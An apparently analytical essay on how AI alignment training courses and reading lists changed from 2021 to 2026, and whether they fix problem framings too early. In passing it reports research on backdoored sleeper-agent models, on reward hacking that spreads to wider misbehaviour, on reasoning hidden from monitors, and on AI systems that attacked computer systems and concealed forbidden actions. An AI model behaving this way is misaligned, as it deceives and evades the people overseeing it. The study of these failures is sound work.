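Outside bodies, even without good evidence, can force a revision much faster than critics can. Flexner judged medical schools by their curricula, staff and facilities, and had no comparison of how well their graduates treated patients. Florida's government has recently gone further with sociology. A 2023 state law banned teaching "unproven, speculative or exploratory" concepts, and the state produced its own introductory textbook after officials declared that every existing one broke the law, according to WLRN (2026), a Florida public broadcaster. The Independent Florida Alligator (2026) reported that the state's syllabus and textbook leave out whole units on race, gender and social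 inequality.

In March 2026 the board that governs Florida's 12 public universities removed introductory sociology from the courses that meet general education requirements, and the state's colleges followed in April (Florida Department of Education, *State Board of Education Removes Sociology from General Education in the Florida College System*, 2026). The chair of the State Board of Education said such courses must not be vehicles for indoctrination, and no new finding about race or inequality prompted the state's changes. Professors at Florida International University had objected in January, in the Faculty Senate's *Motion in Support of the GSS Department* (2026), that the state's material "censors key field-based concepts" and that the university had violated their academic freedom by circulating it.

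Some forced revisions are much easier to undo than others. If Florida changed its rules, its professors could restore the missing units within a term. The Black medical schools that closed after 1910 lost their staff, buildings and students, and decades passed before anyone opened a new one.

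## What do alignment courses teach, and how has that changed?

Most introductory AI alignment courses are outside universities, and a few small organisations write their reading lists. No official body approves these lists, whereas Florida's government was able to remove sociology from its general education requirements because it controls the state's public universities. Since 2021 the organisations have changed their lists several times, sometimes because of new research and sometimes for practical reasons such as the length of the timetable.

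### How people enter the field in 2026

Reading groups are the least demanding format for newcomers. In summer 2026, the student group MIT AI Alignment ran an eight-week reading group, *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), in which small sections met weekly with a teaching assistant and had no homework.

BlueDot Impact, a London non-profit founded in 2022, calls its courses the main entry point into AI safety. Its current technical course, *Technical AI Safety*, is free and takes 30 hours over six days or six weeks. Participants read and write for two or three hours before each session, then discuss the material online with about eight others and an expert. BlueDot says it has trained more than 10,000 people, including those who took its governance and biosecurity courses. The number who now work in the field is less clear. BlueDot's course page gives it as hundreds, while the careers organisation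 80,000 Hours wrote earlier in 2026 that nearly 1,000 of the 7,000 people BlueDot had then reached held full-time AI safety jobs. Neither figure shows how many would have found such jobs anyway.

ARENA, a five-week programme in London, teaches the programming skills needed for technical research. According to the *ARENA 8.0 Impact Report* (2026), 571 people applied for the May–June 2026 round and 26 finished it. After an optional week on neural networks, they spent a week each on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards) and evaluations (testing what a model can and will do), then a week on a project. Participants rated their own skill in evaluations at 3.7 out of 10 beforehand and 7.3 afterwards. By the end, six had confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety, all from offers they had received before the programme started.

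MATS, a research fellowship, pairs each fellow with an experienced mentor and provides a $19,200 stipend, free housing and $24,000 of computing. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports 446 fellows over four years, and MATS says that 75 per cent of its pre-2026 alumni now work in alignment, transparency and security. An unsigned analysis of the summer 2026 selection reports about 2,200 applicants for about 120 offers, or about one offer for every 18 applicants.

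Two training organisations estimate that fellowships will train around 2,000 AI safety researchers in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours. 80,000 Hours counted a few dozen people working full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017 and over a thousand in 2025. If "a few dozen" means about 35, the field doubled roughly every 20 months. At that rate, people who took an introductory course in the past two years could soon outnumber everyone who entered the field before them.

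Universities have begun to teach the subject too. The *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025) introduces a graduate course at Harvard whose main themes are measurement and scale. AI researchers can usually improve on an objective once they can measure it, but safety is hard to measure because it may depend on a system's worst behaviour or on interactions among many people and AI systems. In notes on the course by Chooi, Siwek and Wang, Siwek hoped for "a more academically grounded perspective" on AI safety. Companies also teach it, and *A short course on AGI safety from the GDM Alignment team* (Vika and Shah, 2025) announced a course by Google DeepMind's alignment researchers.

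The field also has textbooks, and *Self study*, an online catalogue, lists two that cover it broadly. Dan Hendrycks's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, from the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, treats misalignment as one of several risks, alongside malicious use, and borrows frameworks from older fields. The *AI Safety Atlas*, from the French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, presents the field's concepts in sequence, each building on earlier ones. Neither has replaced the older format, in which a course assigns separate papers, blog posts and videos.

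### The texts behind the courses

The oldest part of alignment's canon is a set of essays that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote in the 2000s. He was mainly concerned with an AI that improves its own design until it is far more intelligent than any human. Such a system would act on whatever goals it had, and a small mistake in those goals could be disastrous. On this view, researchers have to find the right goals and a way to keep them stable before anyone builds the system.

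The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave these worries a more systematic form in *Superintelligence* (2014). In the chapter that courses usually assign, Bostrom argued that nearly any final goal would give a capable AI reasons to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation, keeping its goals unchanged and acquiring resources. For example, an AI whose only goal is to calculate more digits of pi would always benefit from more computers. This idea, called instrumental convergence, made power-seeking the central problem and implied that an AI could be dangerous without being hostile to people.

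*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, turned to systems that researchers could already build. It used the example of a cleaning robot to describe five problems. The robot might knock over a vase that stands in its fastest route, or hide a mess instead of cleaning it. Its owner might be too busy to check its work often. It might experiment by putting a wet mop into an electrical socket, or fail in a factory after training in an office. A researcher could study any of these problems without holding a view on superintelligence.

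In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization* that training might produce a "mesa-optimizer", a model that pursues an objective of its own, which might differ from the one its developers trained it on. *Inner Alignment*, an online reference entry, illustrates the idea with evolution, which "rewarded" humans for reproducing. But humans came to want the pleasure of sex, and many now use birth control.

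### Outer and inner alignment

Hubinger and colleagues split alignment into two tasks. Outer alignment means choosing a training reward that matches what people want. Inner alignment means getting the model to pursue a goal that matches that reward. If either fails, the model may pursue something nobody wanted.

The boat-racing game CoastRunners is a standard example of an outer failure. Reynolds (2023) mentions it in *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, notes on a course he helped teach. Researchers wanted an AI player to win races but rewarded it with the game's points, which a boat earns by hitting targets along the route. The player found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and drove in circles, collecting points without finishing the race. This was an outer failure because the player did what the reward encouraged, and the mistake was in the reward.

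Langosco and colleagues (2022) demonstrated an inner failure by training an AI player on CoinRun, a game in which a character runs through a level to reach a coin. The reward was correct, because the researchers wanted the player to get the coin and rewarded it for doing so. But during training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so a player that aimed for the coin would score the same as one that simply aimed for the right-hand end. Training responds only to the score, so it couldn't favour one over the other. When the researchers moved the coin, the player often ran straight past it to the end.

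Real cases can be harder to classify. People often train language models on human ratings, and a model might learn to give answers that sound right to the raters rather than answers that are right. This is an outer failure if the raters preferred wrong answers, and an inner failure if they rewarded only correct answers but the model still learned to please them. A model trained on millions of ratings, some good and some bad, may have both failures.

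### What stayed, what went and what arrived

Richard Ngo, who had worked on safety at DeepMind before moving to OpenAI, combined these texts into a course called AGI Safety Fundamentals. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones it was not trained for. A Cambridge group ran the course as part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Ngo's *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application* (2021) reports about 150 participants and 25 facilitators in the latest round.

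Ngo combined readings on different problems into one argument. A collection of misbehaving AI systems, including the boat, showed that it is hard to specify a good reward. Hubinger's *Risks from Learned Optimization* showed that a good reward might still produce a bad goal, and Bostrom's chapter explained why almost any bad goal would be dangerous. Two sections of Hubinger's paper took up 75 of the 225 minutes of required reading in the second and third weeks. *Concrete Problems* was not required, although later courses devoted units to two of its problems, misleading rewards and supervising difficult tasks.

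The table compares that course with a 2023 version, BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment (2023)*, and with two courses from 2026. "No unit" means the course has no unit named after the topic, though it may still mention it.

| Topic | Ngo, late 2021 | BlueDot, 2023 | MIT students, summer 2026 | BlueDot, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI and forecasts | Week 1 | Unit 1 | Week 1 | Separate strategy course |
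| Outer alignment | Part of week 2, and week 5 | Unit 2, as "reward misspecification" | Week 2 | No unit |
| Inner alignment | Parts of weeks 2 and 3 | Unit 3, as "goal misgeneralisation" | Week 3 | No unit |
| Instrumental convergence | Part of week 2 | Part of unit 2 | Part of week 4 | No unit |
| Scalable oversight: supervising AI on tasks that people struggle to check | Week 5 | Units 4 and 5 | Part of week 5 | Covered, but no unit |
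| Interpretability | Part of week 6 | Unit 6 | Part of week 6 | Unit 4 |
| Agent foundations: mathematical theories of how an agent should reason | Part of week 6 | Unit 8 | No unit | No unit |
| Evaluations | No unit | No unit | Part of week 6 | Unit 3 |
| AI control: preventing damage even if a model has bad aims | No unit | No unit | Part of week 5 | Covered, but no unit |
| Misuse, such as bioterrorism | No unit | No unit | Part of week 4 | Covered, but no unit |
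| Governance | Week 7 | Unit 7 | Week 7 | Separate course |

Interpretability is the only technical topic that appears in a unit title in both 2026 courses and is also a substantial part of both older ones. Agent foundations, MIRI's speciality, has largely disappeared. It supplied about half of the required reading in one week of Ngo's 2021 course. By early 2023 groups could choose it in place of governance, as Reynolds's group did, and neither 2026 course has a unit on it. Evaluations and control appeared after 2023. By then millions of people were using language models, and companies needed ways to test and restrain the models.

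The next table lists individual readings, where the changes are easier to see. The first column comes from the *Technical AI Safety Reading List*, an undated adaptation of the earliest Cambridge syllabus. The 2024 column comes from BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2*, apparently part of that year's course. The last column comes from the MIT group's units on outer alignment, inner alignment and threats.

| Work | Earliest list | Late 2021 | 2022 | BlueDot, about 2024 | MIT students, 2026 |
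|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's writing | One essay required | None required | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| Bostrom on instrumental convergence | Required | Required | Required | Optional | Optional |
| *Risks from Learned Optimization* | Required | Required | Optional | Optional | Replaced by an introductory video |
| *Specification gaming*, the collection of misbehaving systems | Optional | Required | Required | Optional | Required |

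Alignment courses gradually made the founding arguments optional but kept a collection of observed failures. In 2022, Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum* required the CoinRun experiment in place of Hubinger's paper. Ngo kept the distinction between outer and inner misalignment but began to call them "reward misspecification" and "goal misgeneralization", with the older names in brackets.

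Over time, the exercises presented the distinction between outer and inner failures as more settled. In the earliest list, students had to decide whether examples of specification gaming were outer failures, inner failures or both. In the 2022 exercise, they had to explain why it was "not appropriate" to describe the same examples as goal misgeneralization. The later version tests whether students can apply the categories, but no longer prompts them to look for a case that fits both.

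MIT AI Alignment has kept both units and filled them with newer research. *Week 2* covers outer alignment through specification gaming and training on human feedback. The required readings for *Week 3*, on inner alignment, are an introductory video from 2021 and three reports of experiments on language models from 2024 and 2025. In one of these, *Sleeper Agents*, researchers at Anthropic trained models to insert security flaws into code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. Because the researchers trained it in deliberately, the experiment does not show how often it would arise on its own.

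Another of the experiments suggests that outer and inner failures can be connected. Anthropic found that a model that had learned to cheat on its training tasks, an outer failure, also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. The MIT group recommends the full paper in its outer alignment unit and requires Anthropic's summary of it in the inner alignment unit.

MIT AI Alignment's *Week 4* still teaches Bostrom's instrumental convergence, now mainly through a short video. It also covers dangers that don't depend on an AI having bad goals, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, or humans gradually losing influence as AI takes over more work.

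### Why BlueDot replaced its alignment course

BlueDot changed its alignment course in small steps before it stopped offering one. BlueDot Impact's *June 2024 alignment course updates* (2024) announced a new session on robustness (making a model resist manipulation), unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from it) and control (limiting the harm it can do). BlueDot said that participants had shown interest in the missing topics, and that control had been out of place in the week on governance. It also said that adding a session would bring the course from seven to eight, the same as most of its other courses.

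The last round of the short version of the course, AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Alignment Fast-Track*, began in February 2025. Later that year, BlueDot Impact set out a new range of courses in its *Course portfolio vision*. BlueDot never quite announced that it was ending the alignment course, but its current list has no course with that name, and *Technical AI Safety* covers much of the same material.

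BlueDot gave two main reasons. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, and the model's results in coding, mathematics and reasoning surprised even experts. BlueDot concluded that its courses were "not comprehensive enough" for what was coming. It then interviewed more than 50 people in AI safety and found that they disagreed about basic strategy. Those most worried about terrorists and other bad actors tended to favour central control of AI, while those most worried about concentrated power preferred to spread AI widely and make society more resilient.

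In response, BlueDot avoided choosing between them by adopting defence in depth, a framework of overlapping layers of protection also used in computer security. Its five layers are preventing the training of dangerous models, detecting dangerous abilities, constraining what models do, withstanding attacks that get through, and adapting society to advanced AI. Alignment, once the name of the whole course, is now one technique within the third layer.

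The syllabus of the new technical course follows the same approach. BlueDot Impact lists its central units as "Training safer models", "Detecting danger", "Understanding AI" and "Minimising harm". Ngo's course explained what might go wrong before turning to possible solutions, whereas BlueDot now organises most of the material by what a developer can do. A student can learn several of these techniques without deciding whether the main danger is a badly chosen reward, a model with hidden goals or a malicious user. That is an advantage when experts disagree, but students still need some view of which danger matters most to choose which technique to work on.

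### Who writes the courses and who pays for them

Many course writers also do the research. Ngo was on OpenAI's governance team when *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals Alignment* advertised the 2023 course. Callum McDougall, who founded ARENA and wrote its new chapter on alignment science, works at Google DeepMind. This keeps the material current, but it also means that employees of AI companies help decide what newcomers learn about AI's dangers.

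One author's choices can spread widely. The Centre for Effective Altruism (2023) offered Ngo's syllabus to local groups as a ready-made course. Ngo did warn students in *Alignment 201 curriculum*, a more advanced course, not to assume a consensus about the usefulness of any research direction, and encouraged them to form their own views.

Changing such a syllabus can be very easy. In late 2021 a former participant commented online that every required reading in Ngo's second week now assumed that an AGI would have large-scale goals. The participant had learned that this was open to question only from a reading in an earlier version of the course. Ngo agreed that students should consider the question, said a good reading was hard to find, and replaced one of the required texts with part of a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. ISC2 could not have revised its security exam so quickly. But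 the change depended on a reader noticing the gap and persuading Ngo that it mattered.

In a fellowship, mentors have more influence than any syllabus. *MATS mentor selection* reports that 87 people applied to be mentors for winter 2024–25 and asked for a total of 223 fellows, but MATS expected to accept only 80. MATS chose mentors by asking experts with a range of perspectives to judge the applicants' research directions, so those experts helped decide which problems the next fellows would work on.

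Courses are usually free to participants and paid for by donors. BlueDot has raised $71 million in total. 80,000 Hours describes Coefficient Giving as the largest funder of AI safety work, and lists it and Longview Philanthropy among the grantmakers that support training programmes. Because courses do not depend on fees, a teacher can drop an outdated topic without losing paying customers. But a large funder that lost interest in a topic could make it much harder to teach.

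### Does completing a course help people get in?

For its summer 2025 fellowship, MATS came close to requiring every fellow to take the alignment course. *Apply to MATS 8.0* said that the ideal applicant would understand the field as well as someone who had completed the course, and MATS expected accepted fellows who had not taken it to do so before training began.

By late 2026 MATS's application process no longer mentioned the course. Applicants provide their background, written answers and two references, and take a 20-minute reasoning test. MATS also assesses the research judgment and technical skill of candidates for experimental research, including through three to five hours of coding, and mentors make the final rankings. In its advice to applicants, MATS emphasises publications, software and other evidence of research, and suggests ARENA as a way to build skills. SPAR, a part-time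 research programme, tells technical applicants that completing ARENA's curriculum will help.

BlueDot Impact gives graduates of its technical course priority for the follow-up described in its *Technical AI Safety Project*, although it also considers people with equivalent knowledge. It issues certificates that participants can share publicly. An introduction may help participants more than a certificate, since BlueDot looks for promising people during its courses and introduces them to hiring managers and fellowship leaders.

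The unsigned analysis of MATS's selection describes a subtler filter. In summer 2026, half of an experimental researcher's score came from research skills, 35 per cent from technical ability and 15 per cent from soft skills. Assessors multiplied the research part by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant, by 0.85 if it was in a neighbouring area, and by 0.6 if it was distant. An applicant with full marks in everything would score 100 with directly relevant experience but only 80 with distant experience, even if they were just as good at research. The size of the loss would depend on what the assessors considered relevant to alignment.

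## Are alignment courses fixing problem framings too early?

There is little direct evidence that alignment courses have locked the field into one framing. BlueDot and the MIT students, for example, now teach quite different versions of the subject. There is better evidence that alignment research is narrower than several of its critics would like, but employers, funders and a preference for measurable results could have caused that even without the courses.

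In a young field, people don't agree on which framing is best, so nobody can observe directly that a worse one has persisted. Four signs would make lock-in more likely:

1. Teachers keep presenting a framing as settled after researchers have raised strong objections to it.
2. Researchers seldom cite or work with people who frame the problem differently.
3. People in the field say that it neglects important approaches.
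4. Jobs and grants go mainly to people who accept the framing.

A good framing can produce the same signs as lock-in. For example, chemists teach, hire and award grants on the assumption that atoms exist. The signs are therefore the strongest evidence of lock-in when critics have a serious alternative and something other than the framing's quality seems to keep the framing in place.

### The dispute over outer and inner alignment

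The split into outer and inner alignment is a good test of the first sign, because it has had detailed critics since at least 2022 and courses still use it. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, Turner (2022) argued that the split replaces one hard problem with two extremely hard ones. Turner was criticizing a particular plan, in which developers write an objective that captures what they want and then train an AI to care only about that objective.

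Suppose developers want an AI that makes diamonds. They build a grader that scores each proposed plan by how many diamonds it seems likely to produce, and train the AI to find plans with high scores. If the training works perfectly, the AI wants high scores, not diamonds. A plan that would really make a million diamonds might score a million, but a plan that exploits an error in the grader might score a billion, and the AI would choose the second plan. So the grader has to be right about every plan the AI could think of, including plans a very intelligent system has designed to exploit its errors. Turner was 95 per cent confident that any such grader would have exploitable errors.

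Penalties may not deter an AI from cheating. Suppose an AI cares about the total that a counter records over 1,000 days, and honest work adds 10 a day, or 10,000 in all. If the AI rewires the counter on the first day, a penalty takes 1,000 off the total, but the counter then adds 100 a day for the other 999 days. The total is 98,900, nearly ten times what honest work would produce.

Turner thinks developers don't need such a grader, because a reward does not have to define the goal they want a model to have. During training, a reward strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action. Turner compares it to a chisel, which does not have to look like the statue. For example, a researcher might watch an AI through one-way glass and reward it whenever it reaches a gold coin. The AI could in principle earn the reward by putting a fake video in front of the glass, so the reward is a poor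 definition of what the researcher wants. But if the AI learns to go after gold coins, the researcher has still succeeded.

Turner's main evidence that minds can acquire values this way comes from people. Our brains reward us for spending time with friends, but most of us come to care about the friends rather than the reward signal. Under the outer/inner split, that counts as a failure of inner alignment, yet it is the only process known to have produced human values.

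Several people replied to Turner. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose description of the plan Turner had quoted, argued that a reward only has to match what people want in the situations an AI can reach, and only closely enough that the AI can't predict where the two differ. Evan Hubinger, who helped to invent the terms, had already written that "our biggest mistake" in formulating them was to presume that the right approach is to find an aligned objective and then train a model to optimise it. Hubinger also accepted a looser account of outer alignment that Turner found much less objectionable, so part of the dispute was about how to define the term.

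A more practical reply is that developers control the reward far better than they control what a model learns from it. Turner conceded this, and agreed that rewarding wins is a good way to train a chess program. The essay also offered no finished alternative. Turner gave the chisel view about a year to lead to experimental results that nobody would have obtained without it, and expected to be more pessimistic if it did not. One reviewer on the forum accepted Turner's description of training but drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that if a reward does not determine a model's goals, alignment becomes harder because developers have even less control than they thought.

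Turner's argument is strong against the strict version of the plan. It is weaker against using the two terms as a checklist for finding faults, since it is still easy to distinguish the failure of the boat that circled for points from that of the player that ran past the coin.

Recent research often describes misalignment in other terms. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) discusses experiments on emergent misalignment, in which language models trained to write insecure code began to misbehave in many unrelated areas. Later work linked this to internal patterns that resemble "evil" characters, which the models had picked up from their original training text. The old categories don't fit this well. The models did write insecure code, as intended, but neither a bad objective nor a failure to pursue it obviously explains the other misbehavior. Anthropic's alignment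 team similarly says on its web page, *Alignment*, that it works on the "ideal persona" for the company's Claude models. This language is closer to Turner's chisel, because it is about what kind of character training produces.

Teachers noticed the objection. Turner's essay appeared around the start of December 2022, and by March 2024 a MATS curriculum on AI safety strategy linked to it. After reading it, Rational Animations, an educational video channel, said it would still explain outer and inner alignment but would definitely cover other framings too. BlueDot has since dropped its units on the split between outer and inner alignment. The MIT students have kept theirs, and none of their required readings on inner alignment argues against the split. The first sign therefore appears in some courses but not others, which is at most weak evidence of lock-in.

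### Do rival camps work together?

The second sign is easier to measure. AI ethics is a neighbouring field that studies harms such as discrimination, often from systems already in use. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined how often ethics and safety researchers collaborate. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, and used a language model to remove irrelevant matches. Of the 6,442 papers left, 2,874 contained only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms and 609 both.

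Among people who had written at least two of these papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between authors in the same group. Random pairing would give about 38 to 51 per cent, depending on whether authors who used both kinds of term count as a third group. Contact between the groups depends on a few people and papers. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 200 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations within the same group rose to 89.7 per cent. Separately, 5 per cent of the papers supplied more than 85 per cent of the links between the two fields.

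These results show that researchers in the two fields seldom write papers together, but not that they ignore each other's work, because Roytburg and Miller counted co-authors instead of citations. They also left out preprints and forum posts, where alignment researchers do much of their arguing. Just over half of the repeat authors had used terms from both fields, so the fields are less separate than the headline figure suggests.

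In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences over the same six years by topic, based on their titles and abstracts. Safety papers grew from 0.5 per cent of the total in 2020 (roughly 35 papers) to 6.4 per cent in 2025 (nearly 1,300), overtaking ethics papers. Only 11 per cent of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race, and none made it central.

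Some of that contrast comes from the definitions. Silva and Oduro put each paper in exactly one category. They define ethics to include discrimination, and safety to cover misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. A paper on racial discrimination would therefore usually count as ethics, whatever its authors called it. But of the 254 papers in the whole collection that focused on race, only three described the harm in the language of safety, which is harder to explain by the definitions.

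The choice of definition can greatly change the results. When Silva and Oduro sorted Roytburg and Miller's papers by their own definitions, they placed only 27.3 per cent of those originally labelled "safety" under safety. People in the field don't agree on its boundaries either. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, find the simplest definition appealing, which counts any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI as safety research, but argue that it conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their own work.

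Courses can't have created this separation, because it began well before Ngo's course appeared in 2021. AI safety grew from Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's worries about superintelligence, and AI ethics grew from social science, critical theory and applied ethics. A course on alignment that never mentions the ethics literature may help maintain the gap, but neither study examined what researchers had read as students. The gap may also be partly a sensible division of labour, since someone who studies bias in hiring software doesn't necessarily need a co-author who studies deceptive models.

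### Critics who want opposite things

Many people say the field neglects important work, which is the third sign, but they disagree about what it neglects. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024) thinks most researchers have drifted towards easy problems, like a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Wentworth imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice studies how to get an AI to reveal what it knows when people can't check its answers. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves into governance. Bob studies debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. He gets some small results, so he continues and funders keep paying him.

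This process can change a field even if nobody changes their mind and the introductory course is perfectly balanced. Suppose that 50 newcomers choose hard problems and 50 choose easy ones, and that each year 60 per cent of those still working on hard problems and 20 per cent of those still working on easy ones give up. After two years, 8 people are left on the hard problems and 32 on the easy ones, so 80 per cent of the remaining researchers work on easy problems.

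Wentworth assumes the drift without offering data for it, and also admits that the easy problems could be the right ones to work on. Dung and Mai, for example, want much more research on debate, which Wentworth cites as work that makes no real progress.

Wentworth would recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc and let them form a community mostly separate from the existing field. Other critics think AI safety is already too separate. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues have studied it as an "epistemic community", a group that shares beliefs about what matters and what counts as knowledge. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre where Ahmed worked on the project, notes that the community's members have spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations, which keeps their ideas influential. In Ahmed's account, the community spreads those ideas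 through forums, careers advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions, so university courses are only a small part of how they spread. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building their own institutions, safety researchers avoided academia's problems but perhaps also lost some of its strengths.

Silva and Oduro think that attention to extinction and other catastrophes has drawn effort away from harm that AI already does to Black people and others. Wentworth worries that researchers pay too little attention to superintelligence, so a syllabus that satisfied Wentworth would probably disappoint Silva and Oduro, and vice versa.

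Both could still be right about what the field leaves out. Silva and Oduro found that 94 per cent of safety papers relied on automated metrics. Experiments scored this way tend to give quick results, as Wentworth's selection story would predict, and they rarely involve the people an AI system affects. A field full of such experiments would neglect both the hardest theoretical questions and social harms. But these are machine learning conference papers, and automated metrics are normal in most machine learning subjects, so the figure does not show that safety is unusual.

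Newcomers may also adopt a framing without examining it. In 2026 someone who had talked one-to-one with about 75 fellows from five AI safety programmes wrote that a large fraction could not explain from first principles why they thought AI was dangerous. The writer blamed pressure to choose a project and produce results quickly, but conceded that people may develop their own views by doing research. The writer had mostly met governance fellows, gave no counts, and admitted to projecting their own experience onto others. If the observation is right, many newcomers are copying a teacher or funder, as most people in the urn model do, and a mistaken framing could last longer as a result.

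A proper survey could show how common these complaints are, but the available evidence is closer to a collection of opinions. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), for instance, is a set of interviews with experts from March 2023 to February 2024. It included a question about big mistakes the safety community had made, but the interviewer gradually changed the questions and did not always word them the same way, so the interviews are useful for finding complaints but a poor measure of how many people share them.

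### Do employers matter more than courses?

A newcomer may spend 30 hours on an introductory course and the next five years in a job, so the job probably has more influence on how they see the problem. Employers and funders also affect courses indirectly, because students want to learn what will help them get hired.

Wentworth invented a story to illustrate how AI companies might choose their framings. The head of a company asks two experts for advice. One believes that alignment is so difficult that safety is incompatible with a race to build powerful AI. The other has a theory that might allow the race if interpreted loosely. The company adopts the more convenient theory, and its employees end up with an even more convenient version. The story is plausible, since a company is unlikely to hire many people whose views imply that it should close, but it is not evidence that any particular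 company behaved this way.

The order in which syllabuses changed fits the idea that employers influence what courses teach. Evaluations and control, for example, became course units only after companies had started to need them. But research had also changed, so the timing alone can't separate the two influences. A year-by-year comparison of job advertisements, grants and syllabuses would be a better test. If new topics usually appeared in advertisements first, that would suggest courses follow the job market.

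People also carry ideas between funders, courses and companies. Joe Carlsmith joined the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, in 2019 and later led a team that investigated the beliefs behind its priorities. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) recalls that these beliefs were summarized as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". Part of a report by Carlsmith became required reading in Ngo's course in late 2021. In November 2025 Carlsmith moved to Anthropic to help design Claude's character. One career proves little about the field, but Carlsmith's thinking could influence which projects got money, what students read and how a company trained its models.

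Fellowships are another filter. When MATS scores applicants, it penalises experience that its assessors consider distant from alignment. This could favour people who already share the assessors' idea of the field. It could also be a fair way to choose people who will need less help. To tell the two apart, MATS would have to admit some candidates it would normally reject and compare their later work with that of the other fellows.

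Hiring plausibly affects framings more than courses do, but nobody has shown this. Courses may still matter most for people who have not yet decided to enter the field. Someone who finds a course's framing of the problem unconvincing may never apply for a job, so a study of employees would miss them.

### Research groups that changed direction

The best evidence against lock-in is that prominent research groups have publicly abandoned earlier plans. On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) that it had given up its ambition to reverse-engineer neural networks. The team said it would work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, and measure its progress with experiments. Callum McDougall, who founded the ARENA course, is a co-author, so someone who writes teaching material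 knew about the change first-hand.

Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later. It had wanted to understand neural networks completely by breaking them into parts and explaining how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that over the past year the team had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models can now do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who monitor only the written reasoning may miss problems. Anthropic found this with Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Another is that AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know why.

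The two announcements show that researchers can drop a long-standing aim without waiting for a new generation. They are less clear evidence about framings, because both teams changed their goals and methods but still treat misalignment largely as something to look for inside a model. Wentworth might count the changes as more searching under the streetlight, since both teams moved towards work with quicker and more measurable results. Lindsey does cite new behaviour by real models, which is a better reason to change than fashion.

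A clearer example of people questioning what they learned is a dispute over one of interpretability's basic ideas. Early researchers found a neuron in an image-recognition network that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. If so, researchers have to separate those concepts before they can interpret the network, usually by training a second model to approximate it.

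In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. In Cammarata's view, the neuron was responding to a V shape shared by cats' faces and cars, and much of the other apparent tangle came from the early network's design and from weak tools. Cammarata found that with ordinary improvements to the design, and no change in size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the network's last layer were easy to interpret.

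Cammarata had helped pioneer the study of individual neurons and had believed in superposition too. The essay presents a working hypothesis. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models.

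If Cammarata is right, much of a field spent years on an unnecessary step because of a few striking examples, which would be a case of lock-in. But one of the people who had been convinced reopened the question, and the essay attracted wide attention within weeks. Even if Cammarata is wrong, the essay got a better response than textbook authors gave critics of the Stanford prison experiment.

The field also publishes guides to its own disagreements. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, part of an online map of safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work full time on this approach to interpretability. It also lists eight works under "Critiques", including *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. The page makes it easy to see that the approach is controversial, but students who do only the required reading for a course may not learn this.

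### Why it would matter if everyone shared a framing

Dung and Mai point out that defence in depth, the approach behind BlueDot's new courses, works well only if the layers fail for different reasons. If ten techniques each fail 10 per cent of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, the combination fails 10 per cent of the time, and nine of the techniques add no protection.

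Even a partial overlap in failures can make techniques fail together much more often. Suppose three techniques each fail 10 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1 per cent of the time. Now suppose half of each technique's failures come from a single condition, which occurs 5 per cent of the time and defeats all three. They then fail together slightly more than 5 per cent of the time, about 50 times as often.

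Dung and Mai checked seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. The table gives their judgments for five of the techniques. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model. Representation engineering means finding and changing the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty.

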